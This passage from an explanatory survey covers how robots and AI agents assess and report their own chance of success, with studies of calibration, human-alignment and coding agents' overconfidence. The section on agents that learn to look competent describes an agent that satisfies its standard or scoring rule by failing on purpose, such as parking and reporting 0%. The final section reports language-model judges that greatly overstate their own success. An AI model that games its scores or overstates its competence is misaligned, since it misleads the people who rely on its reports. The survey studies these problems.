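- Between about 5.7 and 19, the threshold is above 85%, so the dispatcher cancels everything, including dry runs that are worth approving.
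- Above 19, no run is worth approving.

The same report can thus lead to overtrust or undertrust, depending on the stakes.

The calibration also depends on the weather staying the same. In a month when 80% of runs are on wet roads, the robot will succeed 79% of the time. It will still report 85%, and the dispatcher will lose 0.05 per run on average.

Forecasting theorists have a related reason not to treat calibration as proof of skill. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* (2022) that a forecaster can always make the calibration score as small as they like. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) explains that some randomised strategies achieve calibration over a series of forecasts without knowing anything about the process that produces the outcomes. Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score, which is the sum of a calibration score and a *refinement* score. The refinement score is lower, and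 therefore better, when the forecaster sorts cases into groups with more similar outcomes.

The robot that always reports 85% has a calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.1275. A robot that reports 95% on dry roads and 75% on wet ones also has a calibration score of 0, but its refinement score is 0.1175. Its Brier score is only 0.01 better, but the dispatcher's gain is 50% higher because its two reports fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An evaluator who compared only the scores might conclude that the two robots were almost equally useful.

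Designers can't solve the problem by dividing contexts indefinitely, because each division leaves fewer past runs from which to estimate a success rate. Wet runs, for example, could be divided by how heavy the rain is, how worn the tyres are and how familiar the streets are. The divisions most worth making are those that separate runs with a chance of success above the threshold from runs below it.

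The threshold also depends on the dispatcher having only two choices, approving the run or cancelling it. If they could wait for the road to dry, and waiting reduced the payoff by 0.2, a postponed wet run would be worth 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, which is better than either. A report of 85% in all weather gives the dispatcher no reason to consider waiting. Benk and Sokol make a broader version of this point by distinguishing "small-world" decisions, where the options, possible outcomes and goals are known, from "large-world" decisions, where some of these are unknown or still changing. They argue that calibrating trust is useful only in small worlds, and that the hard part of many real decisions is working out what the options and goals are. Approving a delivery with agreed payoffs is close to a small-world decision. Sending the first robot into a flooded city probably isn't, so a precise threshold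 there could give a false impression of rigour.

### When the dispatcher has information of their own

A dispatcher who can see the rain might want to lower the robot's 85% figure. But if they don't know whether the robot has already allowed for rain, they can't judge how far to lower it and may count the rain twice. They can't tell from calibration alone, because a report can be calibrated whether or not it takes the weather into account.

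Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez study this situation mathematically. A person forms their own confidence that an outcome will occur, sees an AI system's probability for it, and then chooses between two actions. The person may have information that the system lacks. If the person used only the system's calibrated probability, the best rule would be to choose one action above a threshold and the other below it. The difficulty arises when they combine that probability with their own judgement.

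The analysis assumes that a rational person follows a *monotone* rule, meaning that raising their own confidence or the system's never turns an approval of a run into a refusal. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that in infinitely many situations, every monotone rule does worse than the best possible rule, even though the system is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

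An invented example shows how this can happen. The robot reports either 55% or 85%, and the dispatcher feels either doubtful or confident before seeing the report. The four combinations are equally common and have these success rates:

| Report | Dispatcher doubtful | Dispatcher confident |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 70% |
| 85% | 95% | 75% |

Suppose the dispatcher feels confident when the streets are quiet. When the robot reports 55%, its sensors have found the gang, and quiet streets make the gang easier to escape. When it reports 85%, its sensors have found nothing, and quiet streets may mean that other drivers have heard the gang is nearby.

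The robot is calibrated because each report equals the average of the success rates in its row. The dispatcher's confidence is also informative, because runs succeed 72.5% of the time when the dispatcher is confident and 67.5% when the dispatcher is doubtful. With a threshold of 80%, the best rule is to approve a run only when the robot reports 85% and the dispatcher is doubtful. This gains 18.75 over 100 proposed runs. A dispatcher with a monotone rule can gain at most 12.5, because approving doubtful runs when the robot reports 85% means also approving confident ones with the same report.

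A dispatcher who had seen the table would break the monotone rule. The theorem is therefore more about people who assume that higher confidence, whether their own or the robot's, is always a good sign than about the limits of rationality in general. Most people have no such table, and they would need a long record of runs to discover that their own confidence was a bad sign whenever the robot's was high.

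A better forecasting system doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that it can arise even when the system outputs the true probability given everything it can observe, because the person's confidence may depend on something the system can't observe.

Their remedy is *human-alignment*, which a system has if the true chance of success never falls when the person's confidence, the system's confidence or both rise. The bottom row of the table violates this condition, because the chance falls from 95% to 75% as the dispatcher becomes more confident. When the condition holds, some monotone rule is as good as the best possible rule.

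Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also prove an upper limit on how much a person loses when alignment is imperfect. With payoffs of 1, −4 and 0, the limit is seven times the permitted violation. If the violation is 0.01, the person loses at most 0.07 per decision, which is a useful guarantee. For the 0.2 violation in the table, the limit is 1.4, which is more than a successful run is worth, although the actual loss is only about 0.06.

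One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the system's probabilities separately at each level of the person's confidence. The robot would ask whether the dispatcher was doubtful or confident, then report 40%, 70%, 95% or 75% as appropriate. The dispatcher would then only need to compare the report with 80%. To build such a robot, designers would need past runs with recorded outcomes at every level of the dispatcher's confidence. The dispatcher would also have to state their confidence honestly before seeing the report.

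### Whether alignment helps real people

In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez test these ideas on an existing set of 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States. Participants identified the period of a painting, sarcasm in a text, the city in a photograph or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI system's confidence. In all four tasks, their confidence separated the two possible answers better after they saw the system's. They did better than the system alone only in the city task, where the researchers found just one violation of alignment. For the paintings, participants' AUROC, which measures this separation, rose from 0.73 to 0.82 with advice, but the system alone scored 0.87. The researchers urge caution because the tasks differed in many ways besides alignment.

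*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI system's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. They won or lost a point each round, and each point they had at the end was worth £0.12.

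Three groups of about 100 people used the same AI system, which was calibrated by design. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, participants tended to see too few red cards when a pile had more of them than the system's probability implied, and too many when it had fewer. At any given AI probability, their own impression therefore tended to point the wrong way, as the dispatcher's does in the bottom row of the table.

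Among participants whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups were more likely to switch to the best guess, by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. The system's measured calibration error was lowest in the least aligned group, so better calibration did not go with better decisions.

This result is strong evidence that it matters how a person's information relates to the system's. It is weaker evidence for the proposed remedy, because the researchers changed what people saw and not the AI system. A fourth group tested the remedy more directly. These participants saw the same misleading selections of cards as the least aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted the system's probabilities using data from another 302 people. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but participants made the best final guess only about 2 percentage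 points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The researchers expect, but have not shown, that a finer adjustment or more data would produce a larger effect.

The theorem also explains only part of the difference between the groups. The researchers calculated how well participants could have done with the best monotone rule, and this hardly varied with alignment, while participants' actual decisions varied more. Poor alignment may therefore do most of its harm by making a good rule hard to find.

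Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) analyse that difficulty in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. In the card game, they sorted people's confidence into four levels, and the AI system's confidence had 13. Without alignment, a learner may have to work out the best choice for each of the 52 combinations, but with perfect alignment the learner needs only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence. Over $T$ decisions, with $H$ levels of human confidence and $B$ levels of AI confidence, the value lost while learning can grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{HBT}$ without alignment. Under perfect alignment, the researchers' algorithm keeps this loss to the order of $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, however many levels the AI system uses.

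They tested this by running learning algorithms on the records from the card game and the four earlier tasks. In every case except the income task, where alignment was poor, algorithms that looked for thresholds lost less than one that treated each combination separately. The tests don't show that people learn in the same way. The proofs also assume that the learner sees every outcome, but a dispatcher who cancels a run never finds out whether it would have succeeded.

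### A report based on the robot's own model

So far the robot's report has been calibrated at least on average, but a report computed by simulation may not be. Suppose the robot's model treats wet roads as if they were dry. The robot uses this model both to plan and to simulate the plan, and reports a 95% chance of success in all weather, although it succeeds on only 75% of wet runs. More simulations will make the 95% more precise but no more accurate. Better planning may even increase the error, because a solver that maximises predicted reward tends to favour routes whose dangers the model underestimates.

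The objection is that this reasoning is circular. The dispatcher most needs a warning when the model is wrong, but the warning comes from the model. Israelsen and colleagues compare the problem with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate how well they do it. The psychologist David Dunning's explanation is that people need the same knowledge to judge their performance as to perform well. The comparison fits the robot that knows nothing about wet roads, but a faulty model can also make a robot too pessimistic, for example by exaggerating the speed of the gang's motorcycles.

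Israelsen and colleagues reply that low scores on other factors can cast doubt on a high outcome assessment, and that an outside standard stops the robot from changing its own criteria for success. They concede that these safeguards offer "only limited protection", because most of the data still come from the robot's own version of the task.

The wet-road robot shows how limited the protection is. Its outcome assessment is high because its runs succeed in simulations that use a faulty model, and its solver score can be close to 1 because the trusted solver plans with the same model. A standard of 80% doesn't help either, because the robot compares it with a predicted success rate of 95%. Only the missing measure of model quality could reveal the problem.

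Once the truck is moving, the robot can partly check its model by calculating how improbable its recent observations are under that model. If they are very improbable, it can repeat its outcome assessment. This brings in evidence from outside the model, but only after the dispatcher has approved the run. The check is also limited to quantities the robot tracks. If the model has no variable for stopping distance, the robot may record a long skid only as a slow journey. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can at best detect "whatever it is designed to look for".

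That leaves scoring reports against what actually happens, for which DARPA's programme asked researchers to measure four qualities:

- *Coverage*: whether the assessment includes everything that affects competency.
- *Correctness*: whether it has the effect of each influence right.
- *Fidelity*: whether it predicts the level of competency accurately.
- *Reliability*: whether the agent maintains the level it has stated.

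The Brier score measures fidelity. The robot that always reports 85% could score reasonably well and still fail on coverage, because its report doesn't mention the rain.

Scoring against real outcomes removes the circularity only where there are enough outcomes to score. To estimate the success rate on wet roads to within about 10 percentage points, an evaluator would need around 75 wet runs. About 19 of them would fail, at a cost of 4 each, or about 76 in total. The evaluator would also have to record the weather, which requires someone to suspect that it matters. And if the dispatcher cancels every run with a report below 80%, the low reports are never tested, so a robot that is too pessimistic on some roads could remain so indefinitely.

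Past scores are also of limited use in a new context. If an agent has accurately predicted how a thousand deliveries would go in a dry city, that is good evidence about its prediction for the next dry delivery there, but much weaker evidence about its prediction for the first delivery in snow, when the dispatcher most needs a trustworthy report. Testing in more conditions beforehand can reduce the number of such first runs, but it can't cover conditions that nobody has thought of.

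### Agents that learn to look competent

An external standard can create a problem if an agent learns to satisfy it in the wrong way, which Israelsen and colleagues note could happen by design or by accident. If the standard for the truck is only to avoid capture, a truck that never leaves the depot always meets it. Its report of a 100% chance of success is perfectly calibrated and has a perfect Brier score, even though the truck delivers no doughnuts.

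Rewarding accurate reports doesn't remove the danger. The Brier score encourages honest estimates only when the forecaster can't affect the outcome, but a robot can affect whether it succeeds. If it has a 75% chance of success on a wet road and reports 75%, its expected Brier score is about 0.19. If it reports 0% and then parks, it fails as predicted and gets a perfect score of 0. Training that gave enough weight to the score could therefore teach a robot to fail predictably.

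Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the assessment separate from the training. DARPA's programme applied its measures to agents that did not use their competency reports to improve at the task, and Israelsen and colleagues have mostly observed the same restriction. The drawback is that a robot cannot then practise on the weaknesses it identifies. Israelsen and colleagues describe an early study, with promising results, in which outcome assessments helped to focus the training of simulated lunar rovers on uncertain terrain. But once a score has guided the training, an improvement in that score is weaker evidence of competency, and an evaluator would need runs that played no part in the training.

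## Tests of robots' self-assessments against what the robots then did

In January 2019 DARPA announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), the programme behind the four measures in the previous section. It aimed to develop learning systems that keep assessing their own performance as conditions change and report it to the people working with them. The announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), describes a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy in these conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

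The rider would still need to know where the 99% comes from. If the car was right 98 times out of 99, its true accuracy is very probably above 94%, and it is the better choice. If it made only ten attempts and all succeeded, a true rate as low as 69% is still plausible. The 99% must then come from something other than counting, such as a simulation, and is only as reliable as that simulation.

According to DARPA's *CAML*, a summary of the completed programme, a system should know what it has learned, under what conditions, and in which situations its strategies apply. The experiments below mostly test one of the programme's four measures, fidelity, which is how accurately a system predicts its level of competency. Coverage, another of the four, is harder to test because experimenters usually vary only the factors they already know about.

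Self-assessment methods draw on three kinds of evidence. Test-based methods run the task many times in a simulator or a learned model. Learning-based methods fit a predictor to records of past successes and failures. Knowledge-based methods use what designers know about the conditions a robot needs. Most of the methods below combine at least two of these.

### Forecasts from a learned model of the world

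The doughnut truck could compute an outcome assessment because its designers had given it a model of the roads and the gang. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022), a neural network learns such a model from data. The method has three steps:

1. The robot takes random actions over many episodes, and the network learns to predict each next state from the states and actions so far. Because the actions are random, the model isn't tied to one task or policy.
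2. To make a forecast, the network receives only the starting state. A planner picks an action, the network draws a possible next state, and the two repeat this until the task ends.
3. The robot generates many such episodes. The share that meets the user's criterion is the reported chance of success.

The network is a recurrent variational autoencoder. "Recurrent" means it carries a memory of earlier steps. It also draws a random hidden variable at each step, so the same action can lead to different futures.

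Acharya and colleagues tested the forecasts on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright for a whole episode. In Pusher, a two-jointed arm has to push a ball to a target and keep the ball slow. Some versions added random noise to the actions, and one version of Pusher varied the arm's strength without telling the model. The researchers compared their network with two others, one that gives probabilities but has no memory and one that has memory but always predicts a single future. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

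| Task | Memory and probabilities | Probabilities only | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The network with both features did best in every case. Small errors accumulate over a long task, and on noisy CartPole the two simpler networks had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 a robot would get by always reporting a 50% chance. A person would have been better off ignoring their forecasts. The network that predicts a single future can only report success or failure, so its score of 0.485 means that 48.5% of its forecasts were wrong.

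In these tests the robot faced the same kinds of conditions as in training. The network captures randomness in the task but not the uncertainty that comes from limited training data, which matters more in unfamiliar conditions. In a follow-up, *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022), the researchers trained a group of networks, called an *ensemble*, and measured how much their predictions disagreed.

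They measured uncertainty as *entropy*, which increases with the spread of possible outcomes. Suppose two networks predict whether the ball will go left or right. If both give each direction a 50% chance, the total uncertainty is one bit, all from randomness in the task (*aleatoric* uncertainty). If one network gives left a 100% chance and the other gives right a 100% chance, the total is also one bit, but all of it comes from disagreement between the networks (*epistemic* uncertainty). More training data can reduce the disagreement but not the randomness.

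The ensemble predicted that Pusher would succeed 99.6% of the time in ordinary conditions, 75.2% with noisy actions and 84.3% from starting states outside its training range. The networks' average disagreement was 0.38, 0.51 and 0.69 bits respectively. Someone who saw only the success figures would prefer the unfamiliar states to the noisy actions, even though the networks disagreed most about the unfamiliar states. That disagreement could serve as a warning that the forecast is less reliable there, but the paper does not compare any of these forecasts with actual success rates, so it gives no basis for deciding how far to discount the 84.3%.

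### Tracking a robot's assumptions

Israelsen and colleagues objected to checking a robot's assumptions one by one, because no list of them is ever complete. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues accept an incomplete list and use past runs to estimate how a given pattern of violated assumptions affects performance.

Designers first write a small program, or *checker*, for each assumption they can identify. For a robot that navigates to a charger, they might check that the camera image has little noise, that the wheels drive straight and that a path to the charger exists. They add *progress checkers*, which track measures such as the robot's average speed so far, to catch problems the other checkers miss. The robot then makes training runs in varied conditions, and a program records the readings of all the checkers and the time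 each run takes.

During a new run, the robot looks up the past moments with the most similar readings. For each of them it knows the ratio $\eta$ of the time the rest of the task actually took to the time the robot had planned. If $t$ is the time elapsed and $P$ is the planned time remaining, each similar moment gives a prediction of the total time:

$$\hat{T}=t+P\eta.$$

Suppose the robot has driven for 60 seconds, plans to drive for another 100 and must finish within 300. After three equally similar past moments, the rest of the drive took 1.2, 2 and 3 times as long as planned, so the predicted totals are 180, 260 and 360 seconds. Two of the three meet the deadline, so the robot reports a 67% chance of success. In practice, more similar moments are given more weight.

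Cao and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the first, a simulated robot made 82 training runs in two mazes and 82 test runs in two others, with a noisy or distorted camera and with wheels that drifted or ran at the wrong speed. In the second, another simulated robot planned with false beliefs about its maze. One component of those beliefs was wrong in training, and two were wrong in testing. In the third, a real Sawyer robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table. It made 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and in 20 of each the researchers altered settings such as the camera's brightness or colour.

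By the halfway point, the estimates separated successes from failures well on all three tasks. They did so much earlier for the arm and the charger-seeking robot, whose overhead cameras covered the whole workspace, than for the robot that could sense only its immediate surroundings. Most of the early warning came from the assumption checkers, because slow progress becomes apparent only after a robot has worked for some time.

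The researchers also changed conditions in the middle of a run. When they added camera noise at a level that had occurred in training, the predicted chance of success fell at once. When they made a wheel drift more than twice as badly as in any training run, the robot began to go in circles. The designers had anticipated drift and written a checker for it. The checkers detected the violations, but the robot wrongly went on predicting success for some time, presumably because the most similar past runs involved milder drift that it had overcome.

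In another trial, a person moved each block away whenever the real arm reached for it. The checker meant to detect movement in the surroundings malfunctioned, and a predictor that used only assumption checkers kept forecasting success. After 30 to 40 seconds, a predictor that used progress checkers gave a high probability of failure. Progress checkers are slow, but they don't require anyone to foresee the cause of a problem.

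Building self-assessment into a robot takes considerable work. Cao and colleagues wrote about 1,100 lines of code to make the charger-seeking robot navigate and more than 2,700 to make it assess itself. They acknowledge that designers could spend that effort on a better robot instead.

Cao and colleagues describe a framework by Frasca and colleagues that lets a robot determine which tasks it can do and estimate its chance of success from stored probabilities for elementary actions. For example, if a robot picks up a cup in 90% of attempts and carries it safely in 95%, and the two are independent, it will do both 85.5% of the time. The estimate is accurate only if the stored figures are, and someone must supply them in advance. According to Acharya and colleagues, Basich and colleagues instead use human feedback to build an agent's model of its own competence over time.

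### Assessing the assessment

A robot that tracks its assumptions can still be badly calibrated. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, found that the arm's estimates had an expected calibration error of 24.4 percentage points. They trained a further model to predict whether the robot's forecast of success or failure would turn out to be right. This *meta-assessment* uses four pieces of information:

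- how closely the current readings resemble the training data;
- how confident the forecast is;
- how much of the predicted total time has passed;
- how much of the task the robot has completed.

The table compares it with the original estimate and with the same estimate after more training data.

| Method | Calibration error, navigation | AUROC, navigation | Calibration error, arm | AUROC, arm |
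|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 9.2% | 0.916 | 24.4% | 0.774 |
| Original method, more data | 3.9% | 0.985 | 17.1% | 0.886 |
| Meta-assessment | 0.7% | 0.939 | 2.6% | 0.948 |

The AUROC figures for the original estimates and the meta-assessment are not directly comparable. The former measure how well the robot ranks successes above failures, and the latter how well it ranks correct forecasts above incorrect ones. The 0.948 therefore means that a person could learn which of the arm's forecasts to disregard, not that the arm became better at telling successes from failures.

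The meta-assessment could in principle be turned into an ordinary chance of success. If the robot forecasts success and the meta-assessment gives that forecast a 20% chance of being right, the chance of failure is 80%. Cao and colleagues leave combining the forecast and the meta-assessment to later work.

They also tried simpler corrections, including *Platt scaling*, which uses past runs with known outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve that converts a raw confidence into a probability. It reduced the calibration error about as much as the meta-assessment did. But the curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can hardly affect discrimination and gives little help to a person who needs to know which runs will fail.

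The evidence for the arm is also weaker than it looks. The 5,612 test samples are moments from at most about 60 runs, and moments from the same run resemble one another.

### Deciding when to reassess

If conditions change during a run, an estimate made beforehand goes out of date, but simulating the rest of the task every second may take more computing power than the robot has. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) use a lightweight statistical test to decide when a new simulation is worthwhile.

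Before the task, the robot simulates it, reports an outcome assessment and stores the range of states it predicts at each step. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction by computing a *surprise index*, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one it observed. An index near 1 means the observation was close to the prediction. If the robot's predicted position follows a bell curve and its actual position is two standard deviations from the centre, the index is about 0.05. If the index falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position and reports a new assessment.

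Conlon and colleagues tested a robot's self-assessments in a simulated delivery task on a 50-by-50 grid. The robot chose one of three destinations, and hitting too many craters on the way would break it. Patches of dust made its movements less predictable. Three methods of choosing were compared. The robot chose at random, used a single assessment made at the start, or reassessed when something unexpected happened and switched to the destination with the highest confidence. With each method, it made 100 delivery attempts with fixed obstacles and 100 with obstacles that moved after ten steps without its knowledge.

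With fixed obstacles, both kinds of assessment led to more deliveries than random choice, with no difference between the two. When the obstacles moved, the robot that reassessed made more deliveries than either of the others. In a separate test, its confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished. However, the robot had an unusually good model, a copy of the simulated world that lacked only the obstacles the robot had not yet seen.

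*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* applies the method to a wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, in simulation and in a laboratory. It uses the surprise test to measure model quality, one of the factors in Factorized Machine Self-Confidence that had not been fully implemented. In the laboratory, the robot drove about four metres over sandbags that its model included, over sandbags that its model lacked, or towards a cardboard box that appeared in its path. Across 20 runs of each kind, the surprise index was lower, meaning more surprise, when the model lacked the sandbags or the box. The simulated robot showed the same pattern.

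The experimenters also ran the complete method, with new assessments, on the real robot, but only as a demonstration in which one of them acted as the supervisor. They measured its accuracy and computation only in simulation, with seven thresholds between 0 and 1. Higher thresholds triggered more reassessments, which brought the reported confidence closer to a reference value but required more computation. The reference was the same assessment recomputed at every step, so the results show that occasional reassessment can approximate constant reassessment. They don't show whether either matches the robot's actual success rate.

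In this set-up, each surprise test took about 0.003 seconds, but each new assessment took 46 seconds because it required ten runs of a detailed simulator. The robot had to reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving, not counting the time it spent assessing itself. A robot in a real emergency would have to wait for the new assessment or drive on with the old one.

The choice of threshold also affects false alarms. Even with a perfect model, a robot that checks three independent quantities against a threshold of 0.1 will find at least one below it about 27% of the time. The experimenters set a minimum spread for the robot's predictions, which makes these false alarms rarer but also hides small deviations that might matter. As with Parasuraman and Riley's alarms, a sensitive test is of limited use if most of its warnings are false.

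### Robots that turn instructions into movements

The methods so far assume that a robot has a model to simulate or assumptions that designers can list. A *vision-language-action model* usually has neither. It is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the wine bottle on the rack" and outputs movements of a robot arm. Its designers train it on recorded demonstrations, and no part of it explicitly describes the task.

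Some of these models output probabilities that could be read as confidence. They divide each dimension of movement, such as the rotation of the wrist or the opening of the gripper, into small intervals. The network assigns each interval a probability, and the arm makes the most probable movement. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the chosen movements and tested whether the average predicted success. It might not have, because the network had learned to predict the next movement, not the outcome of the task.

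One study tested four models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each of its four sets contains ten tasks with 50 starting positions each, for 500 runs per set. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration error before the first movement tended to be lower on sets where the robot succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern, so a designer can't assume a more successful robot will also be better calibrated.

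In the OpenVLA tests, calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse again. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed runs was usually widest around the middle. Late in a run, the network can still assign very high confidence to its next movement even if the arm has already knocked over the bottle, so a person who read that number as the chance of finishing the task would be badly misled.

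Zollo and Zemel propose two remedies:

- *Prompt ensembles*: A language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, for example changing "pick up" to "grasp". The robot computes its confidence for each version and reports the average, but acts only on the original. This reduced calibration error by as much as 40% or so for OpenVLA. On the main measure of calibration error, it helped in five of six settings.
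- *Action-wise Platt scaling*: Calibration error can be twice as high for one dimension of movement as for another, so this method fits a separate correction curve to each. It consistently did better than a single curve, in some cases by almost 20%.

The rewording improved calibration error more than it improved the Brier score. It mainly brought confidence closer to the overall success rate, and did less to separate runs that would succeed from runs that would fail.

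### Learning confidence from successes and failures

Some newer models output continuous movements and have no such probabilities. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead use the network's internal activity to measure how familiar the robot's situation is. They assign a random string of +1s and −1s to every moment in a set of successful demonstrations and train a small network to predict the string.

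The network can't predict random numbers, so it learns the average of the strings for similar moments. The average of many coin flips is close to zero. The expected square of each averaged number is 1/100 for a situation that occurred 100 times in the demonstrations, and 1 for a situation that occurred once. A large output therefore means successful demonstrations seldom contained anything like the present moment. The network also accounts for how far the run has gone, since an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. Platt scaling then uses a small set of successful and failed runs to convert the score into a chance of success.

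The table shows results on three sets of LIBERO tasks for π0.5, a model that outputs continuous movements and succeeded in about 91% of runs. Here AUROC measures how well each method ranks failures above successes.

| Confidence reported during the run | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, always | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear predictor on internal activity | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
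| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant report is the best calibrated of the three, but it can't be used to identify failures, like the 60% that the robot in the first section reported before every run. VLAConf is less well calibrated but much more useful for deciding which runs to interrupt.

VLAConf's predictions are less accurate before the run starts. For a version of OpenVLA that succeeded 78% of the time, VLAConf's Brier score was 0.161 before the first movement and 0.107 during the run. Always reporting 78% would have scored about 0.17. Someone deciding whether to start the task would therefore have learned little from VLAConf beyond the robot's average success rate.

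Huang and colleagues also tested whether VLAConf's confidence scores could identify the runs that needed help. On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of 300 runs without help. When an expert program briefly took over in the 10% of runs that VLAConf rated riskiest, success rose to 94.7%. Help in a random 9% of runs gave 89.7%. But the researchers chose the riskiest runs from complete recordings, which a robot in use could not do. Success was also lower with help in 30% of runs (92.0%) than with help in 10%.

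Another approach is to train the robot's own confidence to predict failure. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, paired moments from successful and failed runs of the same task at about the same fraction of the way through. Training then adjusted OpenVLA so that its confidence $c^+$ in the successful run exceeded its confidence $c^-$ in the failed run by at least 0.2, with a penalty for each pair of

$$\left[\max(0,\;0.2-c^++c^-)\right]^2.$$

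On 100 test runs from LIBERO's set of longer tasks, the AUROC of the same confidence measure rose from 0.45 before the training to 0.73 after it. Random guessing would give 0.5, so OpenVLA's confidence before the training did not help predict failure on these tasks.

The training also changed how the robot moved, because the same probabilities express its confidence and select its movements. Average success fell from 58% to 55%, a small drop on 100 runs. Godwin doesn't establish the cause, but the risk is inherent in the approach. A simple linear predictor that read the original network's activity reached 0.64 and left the robot's behaviour unchanged. The test was too small to show that the retrained model ranked failures better than this predictor. Godwin did not test calibration, so a person can use the retrained confidence as a ranking, but not yet as a probability to compare with a threshold.

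### Changed conditions and real robots

Measuring calibration takes hundreds of runs, and simulation lets researchers repeat a task that many times from controlled starting positions. Zollo and Zemel sorted 500 runs into 12 bins, about 42 per bin, and chance alone can still shift a bin's success rate by seven or eight percentage points. With 50 runs, each bin would hold about four. Zollo and Zemel estimate that an equivalent study on physical robots would need thousands of runs. Their simulations leave out sensor noise, delays, broken parts and unexpected events, and they warn against taking the results as evidence that the models are safe in use.

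Huang and colleagues tested VLAConf on two harder versions of LIBERO, which change things like the objects, lighting and camera position. The OpenVLA model's success rate fell to about 50% on one and 34% on the other, but VLAConf's Brier scores were only 0.045 and 0.033, better than on the original tasks. Some of the changes may make the robot fail almost every time, which is easy to forecast. The researchers also refitted the conversion to probabilities for each version, using runs with known outcomes from the changed conditions. The test therefore shows that the method can adapt to a change once someone has noticed it and collected data on it, but not what the robot would report before then. Even with the refitting, π0.5 seems to have had a few very confident failures when the lighting or the wording changed.

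They then ran VLAConf on a real Franka robot arm for 151 attempts at three tasks and concluded that the confidence remained informative. The table compares VLAConf's Brier scores with those of a robot that always reported its success rate on the given task.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf | Task's success rate, always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
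| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant report does at least as well as VLAConf on every task. The comparison slightly favors the constant report, because nobody could have known these success rates before the runs. VLAConf scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.18 that a single report of 76% for all three tasks would score. Its confidence may therefore help a person see that folding a towel is harder for the robot than placing a cup, but these scores are no evidence that it can predict which attempts at folding the towel will fail.

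## Tests of language-model agents' predictions of their own success

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model writes code, runs commands or searches the web, step by step, until it submits a result. A person can get a competency report from the agent just by asking how likely it is to succeed, without building a simulator or listing the agent's assumptions. But the model generates its answer the same way it generates other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number will match the agent's success rate.

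### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems that require changes to an average of 107 lines of code across four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted them, and each attempt passed or failed a set of tests. A separate instance of the same model then acted as judge and estimated the chance of success. The judge therefore had the same underlying ability as the model that attempted the task, and the researchers varied only what the judge saw and what they asked it to do.

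Before the work, the judge could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run or change anything. After the work, it could also read the finished *patch*, the set of changes that the worker proposed. In another version it saw the same patch, but its instructions were to look for bugs before giving a number. These are the results, published in February 2026:

| Model and actual success rate | When the judge answered | Average prediction | Brier score | AUROC |
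|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After a search for bugs | 61% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After a search for bugs | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.34 | 0.64 |
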